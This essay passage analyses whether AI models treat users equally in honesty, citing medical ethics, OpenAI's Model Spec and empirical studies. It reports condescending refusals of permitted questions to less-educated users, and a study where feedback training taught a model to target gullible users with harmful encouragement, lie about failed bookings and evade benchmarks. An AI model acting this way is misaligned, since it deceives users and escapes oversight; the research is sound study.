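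Finally, no assessor mentions everything. A careful accountant reviewing the plan might skip the spelling mistake on the menu without deceiving anyone. The premise about withholding should therefore cover only two things: objections that would change what the person believes or does about the matter they raised, and wording so soft that readers miss the point, as many did in the study of indirect corrections. If a beginner might be discouraged, the assistant can add encouragement and still raise the objection about the rent.

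### Withholding bad news for someone's own good

Doctors once rejected the idea that people are owed a real assessment. Donald Oken's *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961) reports a survey at a Chicago hospital in which about 90% of the doctors who answered preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. They feared patients would lose hope. Most said they had learned this from clinical experience, but Oken thought their policies came more from strong personal feelings than from observation.

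Oken's doubt was reasonable, because a doctor who never tells patients the diagnosis can't find out how they would have taken it. Similarly, an assistant that hides bad news from people it thinks are fragile can't find out which of them would have coped.

In the late 1970s, Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979) reports that 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer, up from 10% in the earlier survey. Only 264 doctors replied, and those who favoured openness may have been more likely to answer, but that could hardly explain such a large increase.

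The reversal shows that a profession can be confident that silence is kind and then abandon the idea within a generation. It doesn't prove that the earlier doctors were wrong, because by the 1970s cancer treatment had improved, which gave patients more to act on after a diagnosis, and the law on consent had changed. But patients seem to have disagreed with their doctors all along. When Kelly and Friesen asked 100 cancer patients in 1950, 89 said they preferred to know.

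The law still lets doctors withhold information when hearing it would seriously harm the patient, a narrow exception called therapeutic privilege. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US appeals court accepted the exception but refused to extend it to doctors who stay silent because the patient might turn down a treatment. Under the American Medical Association's stricter ethical code, withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent is unacceptable except in an emergency when the patient cannot make a decision.

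By these standards, an assistant would almost never be justified in hiding the rent. The news might ruin the bereaved person's evening, but it is very unlikely to damage their health. The assistant also could not hide it to stop the founder from giving up, since whether to give up is the founder's decision.

The café example comes closest to therapeutic privilege when a user pastes in the plan and then says they are about to kill themselves. The assistant should deal with the danger first. It could add, "There's a problem with the plan to sort out before you sign anything, and it can wait until you're safe." That postpones the details without letting the person think the plan is fine.

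Doctors have also found a better way to spare patients information, which is to ask beforehand how much they want to know. Some patients want every figure, and others want a relative to handle it. A patient who declines the details has made a choice and still has a doctor looking after them. But the founder who says "just be encouraging" may not know that the café loses money, and may have nobody else checking the plan. So although people can normally release others from obligations to them, the common minimum should apply even to users who have asked for encouragement.

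### Withholding facts to make someone's beliefs more accurate

Hiding the rent would leave the founder with a false belief, but some withholding aims to give people truer beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this epistemic paternalism ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) in a 1991 paper of that name. His main example is the courtroom, where a judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors could give them too much weight and reach the wrong verdict.

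An assistant might reason the same way about the café. Landlords sometimes waive a new tenant's rent for a few months. If the assistant mentions this, a hopeful founder may assume it will happen to them and keep expecting 1,500. Leaving it out might give the founder a more accurate idea of the café's prospects.

In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that such interference can be justified without consulting the people affected if it meets two conditions. First, there must be good evidence that it will very probably make some of those people's beliefs more accurate than the alternatives would, and no one's less accurate. Second, the gain in accuracy must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones.

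Leaving out rent-free periods would fail the first condition, because founders who have been offered one would wrongly conclude that their café will lose 500 a month from the start. The assistant can also make its statement accurate for both kinds of founder by adding a few words: "The café loses 500 a month unless your landlord has agreed in writing to waive the rent."

The courtroom comparison also has limits. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides argue about them, and a higher court can overrule the judge. Jurors know they aren't hearing everything. A user has none of these protections when an assistant withholds a fact without saying so because it has decided the fact would confuse them. Epistemic paternalism is easier to defend when the developer applies a published rule to everyone, such as leaving unfounded rumours out of medical answers, than when a model decides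 what to withhold from each person.

### The duty to object

So far the argument has concerned people who ask for an assessment, but the founder who asks how to invest the 1,500 profit hasn't asked for one. In *The Duty to Object* (2020), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people can be required to object to false, unwarranted or harmful statements, even if nobody has invited them to.

Lackey compares the duty to object with the duty to be charitable. People don't have to correct every mistake they hear, just as they don't have to give to every good cause. Whether you must object depends partly on what others do. If three colleagues have already pointed out an error in a meeting, you can probably stay quiet. It also depends on your social position, since people with more standing usually risk less by objecting and are more likely to be listened to.

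Nobody else will object in a private chat, and the assistant has very little to lose by speaking up, apart from some goodwill towards its developer. On Lackey's account, both points strengthen the case for mentioning the rent, even though the founder asked only about investments.

The comparison with charity doesn't leave an assistant free to correct whomever it likes, because even a donor's freedom to choose causes has limits. If a teacher has time to correct half the mistakes in a class and corrects only the boys', nobody would accept discretion as an excuse. An assistant has even less excuse, because it doesn't run out of time. It can ignore the spelling slip because the slip is minor, but it needs a good reason to mention it to one person and not to another.

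### OpenAI's rules on white lies and fairness

Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Failing to mention the missing rent would clearly count, but failing to mention the spelling slip wouldn't. OpenAI also banned white lies meant to make people feel better, though a model can still answer "how are you?" in the usual way.

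OpenAI's example is a user who has cheated on their girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model must not say it's sure she will forgive them if they are truly sorry, which OpenAI labels as lying to reduce the user's anxiety. In the approved reply, the model sympathizes, says it can't predict how she will respond, and offers some general ideas about rebuilding trust.

This is an easy case because the model doesn't know whether she will forgive the user. Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in the October 2026 edition have answers so obvious that they teach little about hard cases, and the same could be said of this older one. If the user added that she had blocked their number, changed the locks and moved in with someone else, "Forgiveness is deeply personal" would be true but evasive. An honest reply would be closer to "From what you describe, it sounds unlikely,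 at least for now."

The ban on lying was one of the defaults that required an explicit instruction to lift. The model could invent statistics for a satirical article if a user asked for them, but it couldn't tell someone a comforting falsehood just because their tone suggested they would prefer one. This is nearly the same as saying that inferred traits don't affect what people are owed. However, the developer of an app built on the model could also lift the default, for instance by telling a coaching app to keep everything positive. OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead people might break its usage policies, but the app's users might never know about the instruction.

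OpenAI gave fairness more protection than honesty, since no developer or user could override the fairness rule. Models had to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a score out of five for a student's proof, then submits the same proof with the student's name changed from Mike to Maria. If Mike's proof gets 5, Maria's must also get 5, not 4.5. The rule allowed different treatment where the law or the context required it, such as age limits. OpenAI also openly treats teenagers differently because, it says, their developmental needs differ from those of adults.

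The October 2026 edition includes honesty and care among its five values. Newsroom America describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. These values could conflict over the bereaved person's plan, and a passage that Mowshowitz quotes suggests how OpenAI would resolve the conflict. A model can raise relevant information or an overlooked consequence to help the user reflect, and can consider how the user might react. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision, so the reply should still mention the rent.

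Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that in the new edition OpenAI also tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

### When softening is disrespectful

Even if an assistant tells two people the same facts, one of them can still object to why it chose its wording. Using simple words with a founder who said they had never drawn up a budget is considerate, but most people would call it insulting if the assistant chose the same words because of the founder's name.

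Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) explains part of what is wrong. Fricker, a philosopher, defines testimonial injustice as giving someone's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

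An assistant would do something similar if it insisted on the textbook's account of wings because the person disputing it was a fifteen-year-old girl. She would lose a correct belief, or at least some confidence in it, and the assistant would have treated her as someone whose reasons don't count. Fricker doesn't think every mistake about credibility is an injustice. If the assistant weighed her argument carefully but got the physics wrong, that would be an ordinary error.

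Fricker's account is mainly about how people listen, but it seems fair to extend it to what an assistant tells people. If an assistant gives someone vague reassurance because people like them supposedly can't handle criticism, it also treats them as less able to reason than they are. They may not notice, because vague reassurance is pleasant to read.

People do this with good intentions. In *Self-Presentation in Interracial Settings*, Dupree and Fiske (2019) ran five experiments with 2,157 white participants, who responded to a Black or a white partner. In one task, participants chose words for a message from options that sounded more or less educated, such as "melancholy" and "sad". Liberal participants presented themselves as less competent to Black partners than to white ones, but conservatives didn't. They also found that white Democratic presidential candidates used less language about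 competence with minority audiences than with white ones, while Republican candidates showed no significant difference.

The effect was small, and the participants changed how they presented themselves but didn't necessarily withhold any facts. Dupree and Fiske think the change may have been unintentional. That should worry anyone training an assistant, because a model learns from text by people who do this without noticing, and then from ratings by people who may find the behavior friendly.

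### Worse answers for less educated users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) present the best-known evidence that models have given some groups worse answers. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 questions from science exams, all multiple choice. They put a short biography of the user before each question and compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography. The main biographies varied the user's education and English. Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston. Dr Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is "not so perfect, yes?" Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't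 get much schoolin'". Alexei, from a Russian village, also had little schooling.

On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. On the science questions, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small declines could have been due to chance. Accuracy generally fell furthest for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

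In another experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had identical hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Model and questions | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
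| Claude Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Alarmingly, Claude got about 255 fewer science questions right for the less educated Iranian than for a more educated one with the same hobbies. For the two Americans, the gap was only 24 questions.

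The other models' results fit the paper's title much less well. GPT-4's scores barely changed here, though it lost 2 to 3 points on science with another set of less educated users. Llama did much worse on science with any biography, including the educated American's, and it did best on questions about misconceptions for the less educated Iranian. Llama is a small model, and a long personal introduction may simply have distracted it.

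Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Neither trait had much effect alone, since Claude refused 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.8% from educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused less educated foreign users slightly less often than when there was no biography. Refusals counted against accuracy, so some of Claude's low scores reflect refusals rather than wrong answers.

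Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% of those to highly educated users. With some less educated Iranian and Russian users, Claude avoided topics such as nuclear power, drugs, female health and the 9/11 attacks. When one such user asked which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude replied that this had nothing to do with fishing, cars or life in a Russian village, and suggested asking a doctor. It answered the same question correctly for other users.

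In another refusal, Claude said that the terminology seemed outside the user's life experience and that it didn't want to "guess and possibly mislead you". But it knew the answers to many such questions, because it gave them to other users. This repeats the doctors' mistake of 1961 with less justification, since nobody needs to be protected from knowing when ovulation occurs.

Some of the replies may have a different cause. Claude sometimes answered as though it were the person in the biography, saying for example "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It had apparently mistaken the user's introduction for a role it should play. Such an answer is still bad, but it doesn't reflect a judgement about what the user can handle. This mistake can't explain the ovulation reply, which is addressed to the user.

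The study has other limits. The biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and people rarely introduce themselves like this before asking a science question. The tests were only in English and covered few countries. Some of the differences the paper marks as significant meet only a loose standard, which chance alone would meet one time in ten.

In later tests of nine newer models, Kelley and Riedl found that user profiles didn't systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions, but a model can avoid sycophancy and still refuse to answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested newer models and found small average salary gaps between groups, but these were in advice, not in answers to factual questions. Neither study shows whether a current model would tell Alexei when ovulation occurs. A developer could find out in an afternoon by rerunning the 2024 questions.

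### Equal treatment and equal benefit

Treating users equally, by giving them all the same reply, can conflict with benefiting them equally. Suppose that, after reading "Rent omitted: −500", 98% of accountants but only 60% of first-time founders understand that the café loses money, and that writing out the subtraction raises the founders' figure to 90%. Giving everyone the terse reply would leave 30% of the founders unaware of a loss that the longer reply would have made clear to them.

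In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished equal treatment from treatment as an equal. Treating people as equals means giving the same weight to each person's interests, which may require doing different things for them. In his example, a parent has two children, one dying of a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the last dose of the drug would not show equal concern for them. The founder has as much interest in understanding the loss as the accountant, so giving the founder a longer explanation treats them as an equal.

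Equal benefit can't be the whole aim either, because a developer could achieve it by confusing the accountants until only 60% of them understood. It makes more sense to set a high minimum for everyone and then help each person as much as possible.

What Claude Opus did in 2024 was wrong by both standards. Alexei got a different reply from the one Dr Williams got, and he benefited less from it. The standard of equal benefit would have justified using plainer English for him or adding a sentence to explain a technical term, but not refusing to answer.

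Aiming for equal benefit is risky because the assistant has to guess what each person will understand. It could, for example, underestimate a non-native speaker who is a professor of accounting. Putting the verdict first and the explanation below it, as suggested earlier for the accountant, avoids most of this problem.

### Sending the same message under different profiles

A developer can check for unequal honesty by sending the same message many times, each in a new conversation, and changing only what the model is told about the user. OpenAI's example of Mike and Maria is a simple version of this test, but it puts both proofs in one conversation, so the first score can affect the second.

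The developer would send the café plan with no profile, and then as the accountant, the founder, the bereaved person and the person who hasn't slept. Some versions should state the fact about the user and others should only hint at it, through vocabulary or earlier chats, because a model may respond differently to a stated fact than to a guess. Other profiles should change details that can't matter, such as a name, a nationality or an interest in fishing. The developer should also send a correct plan, with the rent included and a real profit, to check whether the model reports problems that don't exist when the user seems incompetent.

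Someone who can't see the profiles then marks each reply. Let $F$ mean that the reply states both that the rent is missing and that the café loses 500 a month. For a message $m$ and two profiles $a$ and $b$, the gap in honesty is

$$\Delta_{ab}=P(F\mid m,a)-P(F\mid m,b)$$

If 95% of replies to the accountant and 85% of replies to the bereaved person contain both facts, the gap is 10 points. Because replies vary at random, a handful of each isn't enough to show a real difference. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap requires about 140 replies per profile, and a 3-point gap requires over 1,000. Generating that many replies would cost a developer little, and an outside researcher could afford it too.

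A small gap isn't enough to pass, because a model that never mentioned the rent would have a gap of zero. The developer should also require $P(F\mid m,a)$ to be high for every profile, say at least 95%. Replies with the same facts can be easier or harder to follow, so it would be worth having some real founders read their replies and then asking them what they think the café earns.

The developer must also decide in advance which other differences are acceptable. The four positions set out at the start of the report give different answers:

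| Difference between the replies | Same reply for everyone | Same verdict, different delivery | Full adaptation | Adaptation on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the founder sees the subtraction | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | If the founder asks for it |
| Only the bereaved person gets a kind opening line | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | If they ask for gentleness |
| Only the accountant hears about the spelling slip | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | If the accountant asks for a strict check |
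| Only the sleepless person hears "wait before you commit any money" | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | If they asked earlier to be slowed down |
| The bereaved person doesn't hear about the rent until next week | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if nothing is due | Only if they ask to wait |
| Changing the user's name removes the rent from the reply | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

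The argument for equal honesty rules out the last two rows but allows the first four, because everyone in those four still learns about the rent and the loss. So someone can accept the argument and still let an assistant be gentler with the bereaved person or stricter with the accountant, provided the reason is something about their situation and not a prejudice about people like them.

Full adaptation is the hardest position to test, because a developer can justify almost any difference after seeing the results. If the model mentions the spelling slip to 80% of men and 50% of women, someone may suggest that the women sounded more stressed. Before testing, the developer should write down which traits may change which parts of a reply, and treat every other difference as a fault.

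## Manipulation and profiling

A developer could write down every permitted difference between users, pass the honesty test, and still have an assistant that takes advantage of people. Suppose it tells the bereaved person that the rent is missing and the café loses 500 a month, then adds, "But your partner would have wanted you to open it." The assistant has given all the facts, but it then uses a guess about the person's grief to push them towards signing the lease.

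Manipulation means influencing what people believe or do by getting around their judgement. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This definition fits many cases but not all, since a guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it.

Considerate adaptation, like manipulation, relies on knowing where a person is vulnerable. An assistant has to guess that a user is grieving whether it wants to say "I'm sorry, this must be a hard month" or to persuade them by bringing up their late partner's wishes. Consideration and manipulation must therefore differ in how the assistant uses the guess.

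### Three tests

Three questions can help identify a manipulative adjustment. Does it serve the user's goal or someone else's? Would it still work if the assistant disclosed the reason for it? Does it work through the person's reasoning, by giving them something they can weigh?

| What the assistant does | Serves the user's goal | Survives disclosure | Works through reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the bereaved person sympathy, then states the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
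| Praises the founder's plan because people who get praise come back | No | No | No |
| Tells the elated person that tomorrow's flights to Iceland are full, when they aren't | Arguably | No | No |
| Warns the bereaved person about the rent, adding "your partner would want you to be careful" | Yes | Probably not | Only partly |

The goal test rules out the praise but could allow the lie about the flights, because the assistant tells that lie for the user's own good. The test is also easy to cheat, because almost any interference looks helpful to someone who has decided what the user really needs.

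The disclosure test works better for the flights example. If the assistant admitted, "I said they were full because I think you're manic," the lie would stop working at once. Saying "I started gently because you mentioned your partner" would be clumsy but change nothing. The test shouldn't depend on whether the user would like the explanation. An agitated person might be annoyed to learn that the assistant is staying calm on purpose, but the calm tone hasn't misled them.

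This test applies to an adjustment ChatGPT already makes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), since autumn 2025 it has routed conversations that show signs of acute distress to models that handle them better. Users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT. The routing probably passes the test, because a better reply is still better when the user knows why they got it, but few distressed people will think to ask.

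A general notice that "replies are personalised" wouldn't achieve much. In experiments on sycophantic advice by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, as reported by PsyPost, people often described the flattering chatbots as fair and honest, and validation influenced their choices just as much when they knew a machine had written it. The effect came from the chatbot's endorsement of what the user had done, and making the chatbot warmer and more informal didn't add to it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to vary an assistant's delivery while keeping its verdict fixed.

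The reasons test is the hardest to apply, because people may not examine an assistant's reasons closely. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, with fewer "buts" and "howevers", and were persuaded more. Tomaino proposes that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade, and that arguing is how they remind themselves of their own reasons. Telling participants that the AI could be persuaded made them argue more and reduced the AI label's advantage.

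So an assistant could give the founder a good argument about the rent and still persuade them too easily. It could invite the founder to object: "If your landlord has agreed to waive the rent, tell me and I'll change the figure." That would make a wrong correction easier to catch. It might also make a right one less persuasive, but that seems acceptable when the founder can check the subtraction.

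### OpenAI's rule against having an agenda

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. A related rule bans goals such as revenue or selling upgrades. In the example, a user who is short of money asks about moving to a paid plan, mainly for coding hints and help with emails, and the approved reply is that the free plan may serve them well. The Model Spec also bans covertly pursuing goals without disclosure and consent, unless explicit instructions allow it.

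These rules roughly match the goal and disclosure tests. But the words "of its own" leave a gap, because the agenda may belong to the developer of an app built on the model. OpenAI lets such developers have the model argue one side of a political question, and accepts that users may not know this. It promises more for its own products. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity, and says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

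That last commitment matters most because it concerns training, where a model can learn to please people even without being instructed to.

### How a model learned to pick out gullible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They mostly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, tiny and very old by today's standards, but the experiment is still the clearest demonstration of adaptation turning into manipulation without anyone intending it.

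The model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the situations at the start. In each round it talked to simulated users, played by other models, who rated its replies. Training then favoured the well-rated kinds of reply, and the cycle began again. There were four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and sometimes explain how to act on it |
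| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. But in these first runs every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy. Many real people would rate a difficult truth higher than encouragement to relapse.

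The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Background descriptions suggested that users in the first group were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. Users in the second group were described in ways that suggested independence, and they rewarded sound advice. When only 2% of users were gullible, the model still learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

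Simple arithmetic shows why such a small minority is enough. Let $v$ be the share of gullible users, $g$ the approval gained by encouraging one of them, and $l$ the approval lost by encouraging anybody else. The average change in approval is

$$vg-(1-v)l \ \text{ if the model encourages everyone,} \qquad vg \ \text{ if it encourages only the gullible.}$$

Suppose 2% of users are gullible ($v=0.02$), and encouragement gains one point with each of them ($g=1$) but loses one point with everyone else ($l=1$). Encouraging everyone then loses an average of 0.96 points per user, while encouraging only the gullible gains an average of 0.02. The sensible majority's disapproval therefore protects gullible users only if the model can't tell the two groups apart. If it can, encouraging the gullible gains points whenever $g$ is positive.

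Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem when 2% of users were gullible. The trained model scored the same as the original because the benchmarks don't include the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden fault that only a particular input triggers, though here the trigger was a type of person.

They also had a version of the model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user's wellbeing, and quite often proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply, but a developer who relied on the goal test and asked the model whose interests it was serving would have got a reassuring answer.

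### The attempts to fix it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

They then had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried a plain instruction to spot harm, a longer set of principles, a stricter five-point scale, and using the vetoed replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather. This is worse in one respect, because a traveller soon discovers a missing ticket but may never realise that an assistant talked them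 out of going.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the study can't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to relapse. It does show that if a few would, a model can learn to identify them through ordinary training. The researchers also saw harmful behaviour emerge in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

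Feedback from paid raters is harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. A better fix than filtering may therefore be for developers to let an assistant adapt to users but have someone else judge its replies. For the café plan, a rater who has never met the founder can check whether the assistant mentioned the rent.

### Later evidence

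Later work supports parts of this result. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also followed training on users' ratings, but nobody has shown that it singled out vulnerable users. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. But the models learned to mislead their audience as a whole rather than to pick out individuals.

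An assistant's memory can make it agree more with a user without further training. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, describes a 2026 study based on two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The models often agreed more when they had information about the user, and in three of the five tested, a condensed memory profile caused the largest increase. One model showed no significant change. These results fit the Meta study of one-paragraph profiles and have the advantage of coming from real users.

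### Why commercial pressure favours agreement

A company that lets its assistant adapt to each user has to decide what counts as success. The easiest measures are ratings, time spent and whether people return, and an assistant tends to score better on these when it agrees with users.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports an experiment that Braden Hall and William Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's views, one challenged those views, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

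People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one. People who felt they had learned more may not have, and they may have written longer replies because they were defending themselves. But if Hall and Hart are right, a company that tuned its assistant to bring people back would make it less like the challenging version, which made them think.

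Developers seem to face more pressure to adapt an assistant's opinions than its manner. *Bytes of a Feather* (2025) had 1,000 participants discuss a topic with AI models that differed in personality and opinion. It reports that sharing the user's opinion mattered most for how people rated the model, while matching their personality had little or no effect. Introverts even rated introverted models as less trustworthy and competent. So a developer who adapts only the tone may gain little in popularity, and will be tempted to adapt the assistant's opinions too.

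Lee argues that agreeable assistants are partly the result of users' accumulated choices, and mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which one instruction not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. On this view, the problem is that people may not want the setting that works. I'd put more of the responsibility on companies, because a preference expressed right after a pleasant chat isn't a considered judgement about what kind of adviser to have. The founder who enjoyed hearing about the menu may want a different kind of adviser when the rent is due.

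Developers also face some commercial pressure to make assistants less flattering. Businesses that use assistants for code or accounts lose money when errors get through, and a reputation for flattery can embarrass a developer, as it did OpenAI. These pressures are weakest in private conversations about grief, love or a grand discovery, where no one else checks the answer.

### An experiment on finding the truth

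The relationship experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether agreement keeps people from the truth. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a puzzle with a right answer. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another set of three numbers from GPT-5.1. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

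The researchers recruited 557 people, of whom 504 gave a final guess. Different groups had assistants that chose their examples differently:

| How the assistant chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
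| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group used an assistant told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8% of them found the rule. People using the default assistant did about as badly as those using one designed to confirm their guesses, and ended up slightly more confident.

As with the one-sided facts about a great discovery, this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "up by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers", and that all the numbers lie between 2 and 20. There are 8 sets of three numbers that go up by two and 1,000 sets of three even numbers. If the assistant shows 8-10-12, that set is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, so the participant's confidence in that rule should rise to 99.5%. This reasoning is sound if the assistant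 chose the example at random from the sets that fit the true rule. But an assistant that picks examples to fit the participant's guess would have shown something like 8-10-12 under either rule, so the participant has learned nothing about which rule is true.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. In their notation, $d_0$ is the original evidence, $h^*$ is the guess the user shares, and $d_1$ is the assistant's new example. If the assistant draws $d_1$ from what $h^*$ predicts, then averaged over users

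$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\big]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

so a population of users gets no closer to the truth. In the example, imagine 100 people who all start at 60%, of whom 60 tell the assistant "up by two" and 40 tell it "any even numbers". Afterwards nearly everyone is almost certain of whatever they said, and the average belief in "up by two" is still 60%.

The experiment is also evidence against automatic contradiction. People whose assistant contradicted their guess found the rule half as often as those whose assistant ignored it. With about 100 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between contradicting and confirming could easily be. Contradiction probably helped less than ignoring the guess because 2-8-14 rules out "up by two" but still fits "even numbers that increase", so people moved from one guess that was too narrow to another.

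People were also more likely to leave the assistant that helped most. In the group given random examples, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose assistant confirmed their guesses. A company that looked only at how many users finished would have chosen the confirming assistant. If the people who left were the ones who were stuck, the 29.5% success rate is too high, but it would still be about 25% if they were all counted as failures.

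The task took about five minutes, and nobody had anything at stake. It was also designed so that examples fitting a narrow guess could never show that the guess was wrong, although looking for such examples is a sensible way to learn in other problems. GPT-5.1 is also no longer current. Still, the lesson applies well to the café. The assistant can consider the founder's hopes when phrasing its answer, but it should look for the same costs whatever the founder hopes.

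### What a stored guess exposes

An assistant that adapts to people accumulates information about them. The Scholarly Kitchen explains that memory usually works by adding saved notes and other profile information to the model's input. A note that a user "prefers short answers" is harmless, but anyone who reads a note about a "possible manic episode in March" learns something the user may not have told their family.

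A user's messages may reveal as much as a label such as "manic", but the label is easier to search for, copy and misread. Someone could find every account with that label in seconds, but would have to read months of chats to work out that one person had stopped sleeping. The label also leaves out context, so a novelist who spent a month writing a deluded character could end up with the same label as someone who was ill.

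Several groups might see such material. A partner or parent may have access to the account, and a hacker may get into it. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to detect possible violations of its rules, and after human review it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Courts can also demand records, or prevent a company from deleting them as promised. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI remained under that order until September.

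People who know that an assistant profiles them may tell it less. Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after Edward Snowden revealed US internet surveillance in June 2013, though reading them was legal. Similarly, if people learn that an assistant looks for signs of mania, someone who hasn't slept for two nights may not mention it. The assistant would then lose its best evidence about the users it most needs to identify, and those users would lose one of the few places where they felt able to talk about their symptoms.

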